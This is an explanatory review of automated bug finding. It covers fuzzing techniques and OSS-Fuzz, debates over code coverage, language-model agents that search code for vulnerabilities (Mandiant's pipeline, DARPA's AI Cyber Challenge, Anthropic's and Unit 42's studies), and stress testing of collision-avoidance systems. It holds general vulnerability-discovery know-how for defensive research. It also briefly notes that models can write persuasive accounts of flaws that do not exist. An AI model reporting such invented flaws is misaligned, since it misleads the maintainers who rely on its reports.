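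AFL++ prioritises small inputs that run quickly and periodically discards inputs that add little coverage. AFLFast, a variant of AFL, spends more of its time on inputs that take rarely used paths through the program. *EnFuzz* (2018) compared AFL, AFLFast and a third variant, FairFuzz, by the number of paths each covered in 24 hours, and found that none was best for every program. AFLFast did best on 13 programs and worst on 4, while the original AFL did best on 5 and worst on 10. Choosing an input becomes harder as the pool grows, and Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RandSet*, propose randomly shrinking the pool first.

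### When the feedback fails

Many programs read four bytes as a single 32-bit number and compare it with the expected value in one instruction. The comparison has only two outcomes, so an input with three correct bytes covers the same edges as one with none. The fuzzer therefore does not keep the better input and must guess all four bytes at once, which takes about 4.3 billion trials.

One remedy is comparison splitting. While compiling the program, the tool replaces the single comparison with four one-byte comparisons, each with its own branch. The program behaves as before, but each correct byte again reveals a new edge, and the expected number of trials returns to 4,096.

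AFL++ also has an option called CmpLog, which records the values that the program compares. If the program compares the input's bytes "AAAA" with "PASS", the fuzzer can replace "AAAA" in the input with "PASS". This takes only a few trials, but it depends on the bytes reaching the comparison more or less unchanged. CmpLog is much less useful if the program compares a checksum calculated from the entire file, because changing any byte changes the checksum. GitHub advises removing checksums from the program before fuzzing it.

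Symbolic execution solves for the password directly. It treats the input bytes as unknowns b₁ to b₄, follows a path through the program and writes down the condition that each branch places on them. For the single comparison with a number K, the condition is

2²⁴b₁ + 2¹⁶b₂ + 2⁸b₃ + b₄ = K.

A constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of equations, returns the four bytes without guessing. This also works when the program being tested does simple arithmetic on the bytes first. But the number of paths can double with every branch, and no solver can work backwards through a good cryptographic hash. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) cites a comparison in which AFL found 68 bugs, 76 per cent more than the symbolic execution tool angr. Combining fuzzing with symbolic execution has worked better. In the experiments in *In Bugs We Trust?* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, 2026), SymCC,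 a fuzzer driven by symbolic execution, was consistently among the top four of eight by coverage.

### Harnesses and sanitizers

A fuzzer produces strings of bytes, but much of the code people want to test is in libraries, which expect function calls with structured arguments. Someone therefore has to write a harness, a small program that connects the two. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (Görz, Schilling et al., 2026) describes a typical harness as a function that receives the bytes, turns them into the data structures the library needs and calls the library's functions. The fuzzer can test only the code that these calls reach.

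A faulty harness can also cause crashes that no real user of the library would see. In *What Changed Since the Last Campaign*, the automated bug-finding project FuzzingBrain therefore requires each harness to pass several checks before the project's developers trust its crashes. For example, the harness must contain no bugs of its own and must call the library's functions in the order the library requires.

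Since August 2023, Google has used language models to write some fuzzing harnesses. The Hacker News (2024) reported that these harnesses extended coverage by more than 370,000 lines of code across 272 projects. One exposed an out-of-bounds write in the OpenSSL encryption library that had probably been there for two decades. According to Google, the existing human-written harnesses could not have found it.

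Harnesses also need maintenance, because the software they test changes. Görz and colleagues followed 342 projects and found that coverage usually remained good for years, but about 5 per cent of harnesses lost more than five percentage points of coverage within six months of their last update. In 2024, a security review showed the developers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, that they had accidentally reduced their fuzzing coverage drastically.

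A fuzzer may not detect a fault even when an input reaches it. A C program that writes one byte past the end of a buffer often damages neighbouring data and keeps running. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, let attackers read past the end of a buffer and obtain a server's private keys without crashing the server. An oracle that detects only crashes and hangs misses these errors.

Sanitizers are compiler add-ons that make such errors visible. AddressSanitizer, for example, puts forbidden zones around blocks of memory and checks each access, so the program stops with an error report as soon as it touches a zone. Other sanitizers detect the use of uninitialised memory, operations that the language leaves undefined, and data races, in which two threads use the same data without coordination. These checks slow the program down, and GitHub suggests aiming for more than 90 per cent coverage before switching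 them on. Sanitizers don't check whether the program's output is correct.

### OSS-Fuzz

In December 2016, Google announced OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. A project's developers supply the harnesses and build instructions. The service then rebuilds the project every day and runs several fuzzers on it, including AFL++. When it finds a bug, it checks for duplicates, shortens the failing input, looks for the change that introduced the fault and files a report. Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that, after five months, the service was running 10 trillion test inputs a day and had found over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects.

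By May 2025, the date of the latest totals on Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page, the service had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects. Google does not explain whether the 50,000 bugs include the vulnerabilities, though Görz and colleagues take them to be separate.

Ding and Le Goues classified 23,907 of the service's bug reports, filed up to October 2020. About 52 per cent were faults such as timeouts, memory exhaustion and simple crashes, which mainly make a program unavailable. Another 14 per cent could expose the contents of memory. Only 2 per cent were buffer overflow writes, which can let attackers run their own code. The bug count is therefore a poor measure of how many serious security flaws the service has found.

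Some bugs hinder further fuzzing. If a parser crashes near the beginning of most input files, the fuzzer rarely reaches the code that handles the rest. OSS-Fuzz checked 16,211 bugs for this problem and marked 1,773 of them (11 per cent) as fuzz blockers.

### What OSS-Fuzz missed

In December 2024 Antonio Morales of GitHub Security Lab reported 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, the standard multimedia framework of the GNOME desktop. OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing GStreamer for seven years, but with only two harnesses, which covered about 19 per cent of the code. By comparison, OpenSSL had 139 harnesses, and coverage for the compression library bzip2 was 93 per cent. Since most of GStreamer's code had never run during fuzzing, the flaws are weak evidence against coverage-guided fuzzing and better evidence that enrolling a project in OSS-Fuzz does not ensure good testing. Morales adds that some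 enrolled projects fail to build, so OSS-Fuzz doesn't fuzz them.

Poppler, a library for reading PDF files, had 16 harnesses and about 60 per cent coverage. But Evince, a document viewer that uses Poppler, also installs DjVuLibre, a library for an older document format, and OSS-Fuzz did not include DjVuLibre in its build. Morales found a critical flaw in DjVuLibre, and his colleague Kevin Backhouse turned it into an exploit that takes over a computer when the user opens a malicious file.

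More coverage would have helped in both these cases, but it does not help with a fault that appears only for certain values. GitHub gives the example of a web server that divides by 4,312 minus a number taken from the user's request, which fails only if that number is 4,312. A fuzzer executed the function 1,910 times and covered every line without finding the fault. CmpLog would not have helped, because the program never compares the number with anything. GitHub's remedy is value coverage, which divides a variable's possible values into ranges and treats each range as a separate branch. This produces many branches, so the tester has to choose the variables carefully.

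Other faults require inputs too large or runs too long for a fuzzer. AFL limits inputs to 1 MB, but one flaw in the XML library libxml2 needs an input larger than 2 GB. Backhouse also found a Poppler flaw that appears only after a 32-bit counter has gone through all its values and returned to zero. His demonstration took 12 hours, while a fuzzer often allows each run only a few milliseconds.

*StorFuzz* (Weiß, Holl and Borgolte, 2026) automates the tracking of data as well as code. It instruments the places where a program writes to memory and records each location with a shortened form of the value stored there. Without the shortening, a single 32-bit variable could produce billions of apparently new states and overfill the pool of saved inputs. The tool concentrates on long-lived data and ignores constants. It keeps inputs that produce new combinations of location and value, even if they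 reach no new code.

Weiß and colleagues started StorFuzz from pools of inputs that months of OSS-Fuzz campaigns, followed by the fuzzer LibAFL, had already saturated. StorFuzz did significantly better than both LibAFL and an earlier data-guided fuzzer on 11 of 23 benchmark programs, and equally well on the others. Because the pools were already saturated, extra fuzzing time alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. StorFuzz also found 50 new bugs, some of them 14 years old, in seven OSS-Fuzz projects, including the media player VLC and the programming language PHP. The paper calls them bugs, though Borgolte has also called them vulnerabilities, a stronger claim.

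### Does more coverage mean more bugs?

Kevin Borgolte, a professor at Ruhr University Bochum and one of StorFuzz's developers, makes the general case against code coverage in his April 2026 keynote, *Who the Fuzz Cares About Code Coverage?* Borgolte (2026) cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it as a target. He argues that code coverage may correlate with finding bugs, but a fuzzer that maximises it will spend effort on uninteresting code, such as routine error handling. He suggests that fuzzers should aim to find as many bugs as possible in as little code as possible.

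He also argues that the fuzzing loop is greedy. It keeps the first input that reaches a piece of code and discards later ones that reach the same code with different data. This is called input shadowing, and it can make some bugs much harder to find. Suppose an image parser fails only if the colour depth is 16 and a certain flag is on, and each change appears in one mutant in 1,000. If setting the depth to 16 reaches no new edge, the fuzzer discards the mutant and must make both changes at once, which takes about a million trials. Keeping the mutant would reduce this to about 2,000, provided the fuzzer went on to mutate it. But the fuzzer can't keep every such mutant, because most differences in data don't bring it closer to a bug.

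Independent evidence suggests that new code is becoming harder to reach. Payer (2026) reports that coverage has essentially stopped growing in Google's long-running campaign on the Linux kernel. His group looked for bugs in code that the campaign had already reached, because many parts of it had run only a few times. *A Systematic Review of Integration and Reproducibility of Fuzzing Research into AFL++* (2026), based on 645,000 hours of processor time, found a plateau in the amount of new behaviour that improvements to AFL++ allow it to explore.

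The best evidence on whether coverage predicts bugs comes from comparisons of fuzzers. In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs, with 20 campaigns of 23 hours for each combination. The campaigns produced 341,595 bug reports, which automatic grouping and manual checking reduced to 235 distinct bugs. Within a campaign, coverage and the number of bugs found had an average rank correlation of 0.91. Some correlation is expected, because both totals can only rise as a campaign continues.

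A developer choosing a fuzzer needs to know whether the one that covers the most code also finds the most bugs. To answer this, Böhme and colleagues ranked the fuzzers by each measure and compared the rankings using Spearman's formula,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of fuzzers and d is the difference between a fuzzer's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. If four fuzzers rank 1, 2, 3, 4 by coverage and 2, 1, 4, 3 by bugs, then Σd² = 4 and ρ = 0.6. The actual agreement was 0.498. Even for pairs of fuzzers with statistically significant differences on both measures, coverage and bugs usually favoured different fuzzers on 10 to 20 per cent of the programs.

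Madadi and colleagues, who include Böhme, suspected that the disagreement came from the bug counts rather than from coverage. They split the programs randomly into two halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half and calculated how well the two rankings agreed, repeating this for up to 10,000 splits. They used most of the 2022 data, which came from Google's FuzzBench platform, and new campaigns on Magma, a benchmark that puts 138 known bugs back into current versions of programs.

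| Ranking on one half | Ranking on the other half | FuzzBench | Magma |
|---|---|---|---|
| by coverage | by coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| by bugs | by bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| by coverage | by bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, coverage on one half of the programs predicted the bug ranking on the other half better than bug counts did. Bugs are rare, so a fuzzer's rank depends heavily on which programs are in the test, and a fuzzer that came first on one half often came fourth to sixth on the other. With only one program in each half, agreement between the bug rankings fell to 0.07, which is close to chance. On Magma, a benchmark designed to compare fuzzers by the bugs they find, coverage and bug counts predicted the bug ranking about equally well.

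These results weaken the argument against using coverage to compare fuzzers, but they don't answer Borgolte's objection to using it as the search objective. Nearly all the tested fuzzers look for new edges, so their coverage may predict their bug counts better than it would for a tool like StorFuzz, which could find more bugs in the same code. Böhme and colleagues also note that most of the branches reached in 23 hours were reached in the first 15 minutes, and that a fuzzer may continue to find bugs after its coverage stops growing.

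Bug counts also have problems. *Magma* (2020) points out that many crashes can come from one bug and that tools for removing duplicates are unreliable, so someone has to examine the crashes to get a true count. Putting known bugs back into a program avoids this work, but it favours fuzzers that are good at finding the kinds of bug people have already found. Two runs of the same fuzzer can also give different results by chance. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) examined published comparisons and found none that had followed all the steps it considered necessary, such as repeating runs and choosing a strong baseline. Its experiments used more than 50,000 hours of processor time and showed that skipping these steps could easily lead to wrong conclusions.

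The FuzzBench comparison counted only errors that AddressSanitizer could detect. Borgolte expects these errors to matter less as programmers move to languages that prevent memory errors. He expects most of the remaining bugs to be mistakes in a program's logic, which fuzzers will need better oracles to detect. He also believes well-applied fuzzing could have found the bugs that language models have recently found by reading code, though not necessarily at lower cost.

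## Language-model agents that search code for flaws

The models that Borgolte had in mind find bugs by reading source code, whereas a fuzzer needs no description of what the code is for. An agent looks for something the programmer assumed, writes an input that would make the assumption false, and runs the program to see what happens. This method can easily find the flaw in the web server that fails only on the number 4,312, because that number appears in the code.

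### From mutation to hypothesis

Suppose a web shop lets customers download invoices by number. The code checks that the customer has signed in but not that the invoice belongs to that customer. A fuzzer could send this page a million altered requests and report no flaw, because the page returns invoices and ordinary error messages without crashing.

An agent reading the same code may find that the order and address pages check that the signed-in customer owns the record, while the invoice page does not. It may then hypothesize that one customer can read another's invoices. To test this, it can send one request from a second account for an invoice that belongs to the first. If the second account receives the invoice, the flaw is confirmed.

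The main difference from fuzzing is that the agent supplies the oracle (the test of whether a behaviour is a flaw) as well as the input. It also has no search objective in the usual sense, because no score rises as it gets closer to a flaw. Its feedback is text, such as an error message or the value of a variable in a debugger. Each attempt is therefore far more informative than a fuzzer's, but also far slower and more expensive. IBM describes a loop in which the agent generates test inputs in an isolated environment, runs them, observes the behaviour and revises, until it has a candidate flaw that a researcher can check by hand. The check is necessary because a model can write a persuasive account of a flaw that does not exist.

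### One pipeline from start to finish

Mandiant, Google's security consulting and incident response business, has used the Agentic Vulnerability Discovery Harness (AVDH) since late 2025. ("Harness" here means the program that directs the agents, not the small test program a fuzzer needs.) Google Cloud's *Staying Ahead of Adversarial AI Through Agentic Source Code Review* (2026) describes AVDH's stages, and the invoice fault can show what each one would do.

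The first stage builds a threat model, a description of who can reach which parts of the software and what they are allowed to do. An Explorer agent works out what kind of program the software is, marks directories to skip, such as those with tests, and sends specialist agents to study areas such as authentication and routing. Another agent combines their notes. For the shop, the threat model should record that ordinary customers can reach the invoice page. A consultant checks the threat model before the next stage begins, because an error in it would affect every later stage.

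Discovery agents then search every file in scope for entry points, where outside input enters the program. This is bulk work, so Mandiant uses a small, cheap model for it. For each entry point selected for analysis, an Enrichment agent collects the related code from across the codebase. A permission check may be several function calls and several files away from the page it protects, so an agent that saw only the page could easily report the check as missing.

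Two kinds of agent turn this material into hypotheses. The Access Control agent looks for checks that the code never makes or makes against the wrong identity, so it would be the one to raise the invoice fault. The Data Flow Analysis agent follows user input through the program to see if it reaches a dangerous operation, such as a database query, without proper cleaning. Both agents guess freely and do little to check their guesses. The consultant sets a confidence filter that limits how many go forward. Google Cloud doesn't say how Mandiant chooses the setting, but a strict setting must discard some real flaws.

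Several Validation agents then assess each hypothesis. They run at a high temperature, which makes their output more random, so that they raise different objections. Another agent reads their verdicts and marks the hypothesis confirmed, disproven, or rejected because it does not fit the threat model. Agreement among the validators is weaker evidence than agreement among different people, because agents built on similar models probably share blind spots. Mandiant's consultants then try to reproduce every confirmed finding on a running copy of the software and discard those they cannot reproduce.

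Mandiant adds rules based on its consultants' experience to catch flaws the agents miss, arranged by programming language, framework and type of vulnerability. It tests changes to the system on private, purpose-built programs containing flaws that people have confirmed are exploitable. The programs are private because a model may have memorised the answers to a public test set. Google Cloud gives no scores from these tests, so outsiders cannot tell what share of the flaws AVDH finds.

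In ten months, AVDH produced tens of thousands of findings from tens of millions of lines of code. Twelve have CVE numbers, which are entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and another dozen are going through disclosure. Much of this work is on clients' private code, which would not normally get CVE numbers, so the ratio of CVEs to findings is not an error rate. In one investigation of stolen source code, Mandiant reports more than 100 genuine critical vulnerabilities in two days.

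### The AI Cyber Challenge

A contest with planted flaws gives a better measure because the organisers know what there is to find. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the entrants' code and the organisers' records. Seven teams, selected from 42, entered systems that had to find and repair vulnerabilities in real open-source C and Java programs. The systems ran for about 143 hours with no human help. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models.

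The organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand, basing them on past ones, so that no language model could have seen them in training. A system proved a flaw by submitting an input that triggered it through a supplied fuzzing harness. A proof earned one or two points, depending on speed, while a working patch earned three to six. A team that was wrong half the time lost only 6 per cent of its score, whereas a volunteer maintainer would be much less forgiving of false reports.

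According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent). In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37 per cent and patched 25 per cent. In the final, they also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, six in C and twelve in Java, and supplied patches for 11 of them. The maintainers independently found and fixed one of the 18.

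The systems that produced these totals combined language models with fuzzers. Five of the seven teams developed both methods and passed results between them. The fuzzer could use an agent's failed attempt to trigger a flaw as a seed, and an agent could start from a fuzzer input that had reached suspicious code. The other two teams relied on fuzzing to find bugs and used language models for supporting tasks, such as writing seeds.

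Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, nearly 80 per cent more than the runner-up, Trail of Bits, mostly because its system kept running. The systems built by Trail of Bits and third-placed Theori stopped working before the end. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that just applied standard techniques reliably would have ranked among the top three. The final scores are therefore a poor guide to which search method is best.

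### Flaws in released software

Agents had already found flaws outside contests by then. In late 2024 Google's Big Sleep found an exploitable memory error in SQLite, a database built into many other programs. IBM calls this the first public case of an agent finding a previously unknown error of this type in widely used software. Less than a year later Big Sleep found another vulnerability, CVE-2025-6965. Attackers were already tracking it but had not yet built an exploit when the developers patched it. These two finds show that the method can work, but they are too few to show how often it does.

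In February 2026, Anthropic published work by Carlini, Lucas and colleagues, who used the model Claude Opus 4.6 to search open-source projects for vulnerabilities. They put the model in a virtual machine with the latest versions of the projects and ordinary tools, including debuggers and fuzzers, but gave it no special instructions for using the tools. They report more than 500 validated high-severity vulnerabilities. Some were decades old, and the affected software included some of the most heavily fuzzed projects.

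Anthropic's researchers looked only for memory corruption, because a crash or a report from AddressSanitizer can confirm it. The model then critically reviewed the crashes it had found, removed duplicates and ranked the rest. The researchers checked each of the early findings and wrote the patches, and outside researchers joined the work as the number of findings grew. The study reports the findings that passed these checks, but not how many candidates failed or what the search cost.

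In GhostScript, which processes PDF files, the agent tried fuzzing and then reading the code, but neither found a flaw. It then searched the project's history, found an old change that had added a missing bounds check, and looked for other places that called the same function. One of them still lacked the check. In OpenSC, a tool for smart cards, fuzzing failed again, and the agent searched for functions that programmers often misuse. It found a line that joined strings in a buffer that might be too small. Existing fuzzers seldom reached that line because many conditions had to hold first.

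The third flaw was in CGIF, a library for GIF images, which was written on the assumption that compressed data is always smaller than the original. No lossless compressor can guarantee this, because there are 2ⁿ possible files of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, so at least one file must stay the same length or grow. The agent worked out from the compression algorithm how to build an image that grew when compressed, and the compressed data overflowed the buffer.

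In a second Anthropic study, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report that the same model found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. As an outside check, Mozilla, which develops Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in all of 2025. Anthropic has since extended the work to critical software under Project Glasswing, using the newer model that Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*.

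### NOVA's 14,090 findings

The largest claim comes from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* reports that the group's system, NOVA, examined 3,915 open-source projects in two months and confirmed 14,090 vulnerabilities, only 85 of which matched public records. NOVA builds a working demonstration of each candidate vulnerability and replays it in a clean environment. Only 1,121 findings, or 8 per cent, were memory, calculation, resource or denial-of-service faults, the kinds that fuzzers handle well. The rest were mostly logic faults, such as missing permission checks.

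Nobody outside Unit 42 can confirm this. According to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs*, Unit 42 has not named one affected project, published one CVE number or said when it reported any of the flaws to maintainers. Wordfence's *A New Threat Landscape Meets A New Kind of Defender* (2026) credits its agent PRISM with far fewer vulnerabilities, 88 published in 30 days, but other people can look them up. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* says that the research company VulnCheck attributed 1,061 vulnerabilities to AI-assisted discovery in its report on the first half of 2026. Unit 42's total is about 13 times that number.

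The total may also overstate the number of separate faults. Unit 42 lists 4,141 "downstream exposures", cases where an application's own code can reach a flaw in a package it uses. It is unclear whether the 14,090 includes these, but if it does, there are at most 9,949 other findings. The 14,090 findings are also very unevenly spread. Eighty-two projects in PHP, C, C++, Java and a few other languages produced 7,973 of them, about 97 each, while 3,833 Go and JavaScript packages produced 6,117, fewer than two each.

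The 8 per cent figure cannot be used to compare agents with fuzzers, because only 39 of the 3,915 projects were in C or C++, the languages that fuzzers mostly test and in which programmers manage memory by hand. Languages such as JavaScript and Go prevent most memory errors, so any search of mainly such code will find few of them. Unit 42 reports that memory and resource faults dominated in the C and C++ projects. If the findings are real, the figure does show that agents can look for logic faults in bulk.

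Unit 42 also ran several models on the same 14 projects. The most productive found 235 confirmed flaws, including 185 that no other model found, and the least productive found 139, including 93 that no other model found. Each model therefore missed many flaws in a single pass. Unit 42 concludes that users need several models, but it gives no figures for how much the results vary between runs of the same model. Two such runs may also find different flaws, so part of the apparent benefit of using several models may come from searching more times.

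### Scaffolds and costs

Carlini and colleagues stress that Opus 4.6 needed no special scaffold (the surrounding program that assigns tasks and checks answers). Unit 42 found that a single model asked to look for vulnerabilities produces too much noise and skips parts of the code. The two reports may differ because they looked for different kinds of flaw. Checking for a crash rules out wrong guesses about memory errors with little effort, but someone has to organise a way to check a suspected permission fault. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), the developer of a scaffold called IronCurtain argues that much of the ability to find flaws comes from the scaffold. He reports finding new flaws with Opus 4.6, with the smaller Sonnet 4.6, and with GLM 5.1, whose weights anyone can download.

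Published costs are low. Sean Heelan, an independent researcher, used OpenAI's o3 to find a flaw in the Linux kernel, and IBM reports that the 100 runs cost about $116. Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026) reports that finding a serious flaw in the core of WordPress, the website software, with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra took about ten hours and cost about $25. *Revelio*, an agent that uses a small model to propose flaws and a larger one to confirm them, cost roughly $300 to run on nine projects.

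Heelan's and Searchlight Cyber's figures cover only successful searches. A researcher who spends $25 on each of 40 projects and finds one flaw has spent $1,000 on it, plus the time spent checking the other 39 results. In DARPA's contest, the widely quoted figure of $152 is the cost of each scoring submission, which might be a crash, a patch or a verdict on someone else's bug report. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending at $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. The total comes to about $5,000 for each of the 72 separate flaws found, though it also paid for patches and for seven teams finding many of the same flaws.

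### Could fuzzers have found the same flaws?

Google hopes AI will find vulnerabilities that fuzzing cannot, according to iTnews' *Google's Big Sleep security AI agent foils bug exploitation*. Carlini and colleagues also argue that a fuzzer could cover every line and branch of the CGIF library and still miss its flaw, because triggering it takes a very specific sequence of operations. Borgolte thinks better fuzzing could have caught both this flaw and the one in GhostScript. In Borgolte's view, fuzzers missed the CGIF flaw only because they lacked feedback about data, and missed the GhostScript flaw because of a poor harness or insufficient exploration, perhaps combined with the same lack of feedback.

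Anthropic and Borgolte both accept that code coverage would not have led a fuzzer to the CGIF flaw, so they disagree less about it than it seems. Borgolte counts tools that also track data, such as StorFuzz, as fuzzers. The bugs StorFuzz found in OSS-Fuzz projects are good evidence that better fuzzing can find bugs that ordinary fuzzing misses, but they do not show that it would find these particular ones. Someone could test that fairly easily by running StorFuzz on the versions of GhostScript and CGIF that Anthropic examined, but Borgolte's keynote reports no such test. The OpenSC flaw fits his view well, because seeds or a harness that satisfied the preconditions would bring a fuzzer to the vulnerable line more often.

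His argument is weakest for logic faults. Feedback about data may lead a fuzzer to request another customer's invoice, but the fuzzer won't count the reply as a failure unless someone has written a rule about who may see what. A person can write such a rule for a single program. NOVA's developers claim to have done the equivalent for thousands of programs, so their findings on logic faults would be the most valuable to check.

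For flaws that a fuzzer's oracle can detect, the best evidence comes from the AI Cyber Challenge. Zhang and colleagues ran a standard parallel fuzzer, without a language model, on the 63 planted flaws. With up to six hours and 16 processor cores for each harness, it found 34 of them, each in at least one of three attempts. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow complicated formats and the supplied seeds were worse. The teams found 54 flaws, including at least 20 that this fuzzer missed.

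The Java scores are also the fairest basis for comparing the teams, because most systems were still running when those tasks came out. Theori's system, built around agents, scored highest for finding Java flaws, with 31.6 points. FuzzingBrain, which had put little work into fuzzing, came second with 29.7. These scores favour agents, although Team Atlanta, at 27.0, lost a whole group of Java tasks to a fault in its own system. But BugBuster, a system based on fuzzing in which language models only helped with jobs such as writing seeds, scored 21.1. Each flaw earned at most two points, so BugBuster must have found at least 11. It had more time and better fuzzing techniques than the standard fuzzer, so the seeds don't account for its whole score. Still, the result supports Borgolte's view that much of the difficulty lies in how people set fuzzers up.

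A mutator could in principle eventually produce any file that an agent writes, so asking whether fuzzing could find a bug is useful only for a fixed budget. The standard fuzzer used 8,906 processor hours. At an assumed five cents an hour, that is about $445, or $13 for each flaw it found, which is cheaper than any of the agents' figures above. But Zhang and colleagues gave the fuzzer only harnesses that could reach a flaw, while the teams also had to choose among up to 55 harnesses in a project. A fair budget would include the cost of choosing or writing harnesses and of having people check the agents' reports.

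The choice of software matters just as much. Maintainers of projects that OSS-Fuzz has tested for years have already fixed many of the bugs that fuzzers find easily, so almost any new method will find bugs that fuzzing missed. StorFuzz benefits from this as much as Claude does. A fair comparison would use newly planted flaws or code that nobody has searched. It would also repeat every run on many programs, because bug counts from a few programs are unreliable even for ranking fuzzers.

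It would also have to separate the benefit of reading code from the benefit of setting up a fuzzer well. One group of runs could use an agent with no fuzzer, and another could use a data-guided fuzzer with harnesses and seeds from the same language model, on the same budget. If the fuzzer found as many crashes as the agent, Borgolte would be right about memory errors, and the language model's main contribution would be preparing the harnesses and seeds. If the agent still found more, reading the code would have a benefit that better inputs and feedback do not replace.

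## Failures that take a sequence of steps

Fuzzers and code-reading agents usually give the target one complete input and check the result, which is not enough for a system that acts over time. A collision-avoidance system tells a pilot to climb, the pilot responds, the other aircraft turns, and the system then has to handle a situation it helped to create. The same is true of a car in traffic or a program playing a board game. Each event in a failing run may be harmless alone, so the searcher has to look for sequences of events that lead to failure.

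The number of possible sequences grows very quickly with their length. In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) looked for crashes on a simulated highway by controlling the eight vehicles nearest to a self-driving car. Each vehicle had five options at each step: accelerate, brake, change lane left, change lane right, or carry on as before. That makes 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations per step and about 8 × 10⁵⁵ sequences over ten steps.

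### Scoring a whole run

Engineers often write safety rules in signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for quantities that change over time. Falsification means searching for a sequence of disturbances that makes a run's robustness negative, which means the run breaks the rule.

Take the rule that a car's separation from the car ahead stays above zero, where separation d is the gap in metres minus a required safety margin. The word "always" in a formula tells the computer to take the smallest value over the run:

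ρ = min over t of d(t).

| Run | Separation, second by second | Robustness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0, 3.5, 2.0, 4.0 | 2.0 | obeys the rule |
| B | 6.0, 2.8, 0.7, 1.9 | 0.7 | obeys the rule |
| C | 6.0, 2.1, −0.1, 0.4 | −0.1 | breaks the rule |

Runs A and B both obey the rule, but B comes closer to breaking it, so the searcher should vary B next. If B differs from A only because the car ahead brakes harder, an obvious next step is to make that car brake harder still, which may produce C.

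Robustness also gives a margin of safety. In run A, the separation could change by any amount under 2.0 metres at every moment and the car would still obey the rule. But the minimum reflects only the worst moment, so a car that follows at 0.7 for a full minute gets the same score as one that drops to 0.7 for an instant, although most people would consider the first more dangerous.

Rules with "eventually" use the largest value instead. Corso and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that must come within 10 feet of its goal in the next 100 seconds. The robustness is the largest value of 10 minus the distance to the goal during that time. A vehicle whose closest approach is 4 feet scores 6, and one whose closest approach is 15 feet scores −5.

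The limits on what other vehicles may do can also be written as formulas. In *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents*, Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2019) use temporal logic to rule out behaviour such as a car reversing into the one behind it on the highway. They also point out that a fixed sequence of disturbances soon goes out of date. In their grid-world example, a pursuer traps its target in the top left corner by moving up three times and left twice. If the target starts in that corner, or moves two squares at a time, the same five moves no longer work. Qin and colleagues therefore train a policy, and report that trained adversaries still found violations after changes to the vehicle under test, without retraining.

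### Adaptive stress testing

Lee and colleagues use adaptive stress testing to find the most probable failure. The method treats the search as a Markov decision process, in which a decision-maker repeatedly observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Here the state is the simulator's state, and the actions are disturbances in the environment, such as another pilot's turn.

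At each step before the end, the searcher receives a reward of log p(x | s), the logarithm of the probability (or probability density) of disturbance x in state s. The reward for a failure and the miss-distance penalty for a safe run come only at the end. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most probable failing run has the highest total reward of all failing runs.

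Suppose one collision needs three disturbances with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. Their product is 0.002, and their natural logarithms add up to −6.2. Another collision needs two ordinary events with probability 0.9 each and one rare event with probability 0.001. The product is 0.00081 and the sum is −7.1, so the search ranks the first collision higher, even if the second is more violent. The reward for a failure has to be much larger than the reward for a safe ending. Otherwise the search may return a probable near miss instead of a less probable collision.

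Lee and colleagues had to test software that hid its internal state, so they could not save a situation and return to it. Instead, they had the search choose seeds, the numbers that initialise the simulator's random-number generator. The same list of seeds always produces the same run, so the search can return to any earlier point by replaying the seeds up to that point. Hill climbing would not work on seeds, because neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances.

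They used Monte Carlo tree search instead, which builds a tree of seed sequences and spends most of its runs on the promising branches. Among the seeds it has already tried in a given situation, it picks the one with the highest value of

Q + c√(ln N / n),

where Q is the average reward after choosing that seed, N is the number of visits to the situation, n is the number of times the search has tried the seed there, and c is a constant. The second term favours seeds with few trials, since their averages are unreliable. The search also adds new seeds from time to time and completes each new branch with random ones.

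### Testing an aircraft collision-avoidance system

Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, which large aircraft carry to warn pilots of possible collisions and tell them to climb or descend. They used a statistical model based on US radar records to set up 100 two-aircraft encounters. In each one, the search ran for 2,000 iterations and controlled what the pilots did when they had no instruction to follow. It found near mid-air collisions in 18 of the 100. In a comparison with equal computing time, random sampling found none. The search also found 25 near mid-air collisions in a separate set of 100 three-aircraft encounters.

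The 18 per cent is the search's success rate and is a poor guide to the risk to passengers. Lee and colleagues cite a study of almost six million simulated encounters that estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision at about 1.7 in 10,000 for a later prototype. At that rate, a hundred random encounters would contain 0.017 near mid-air collisions on average.

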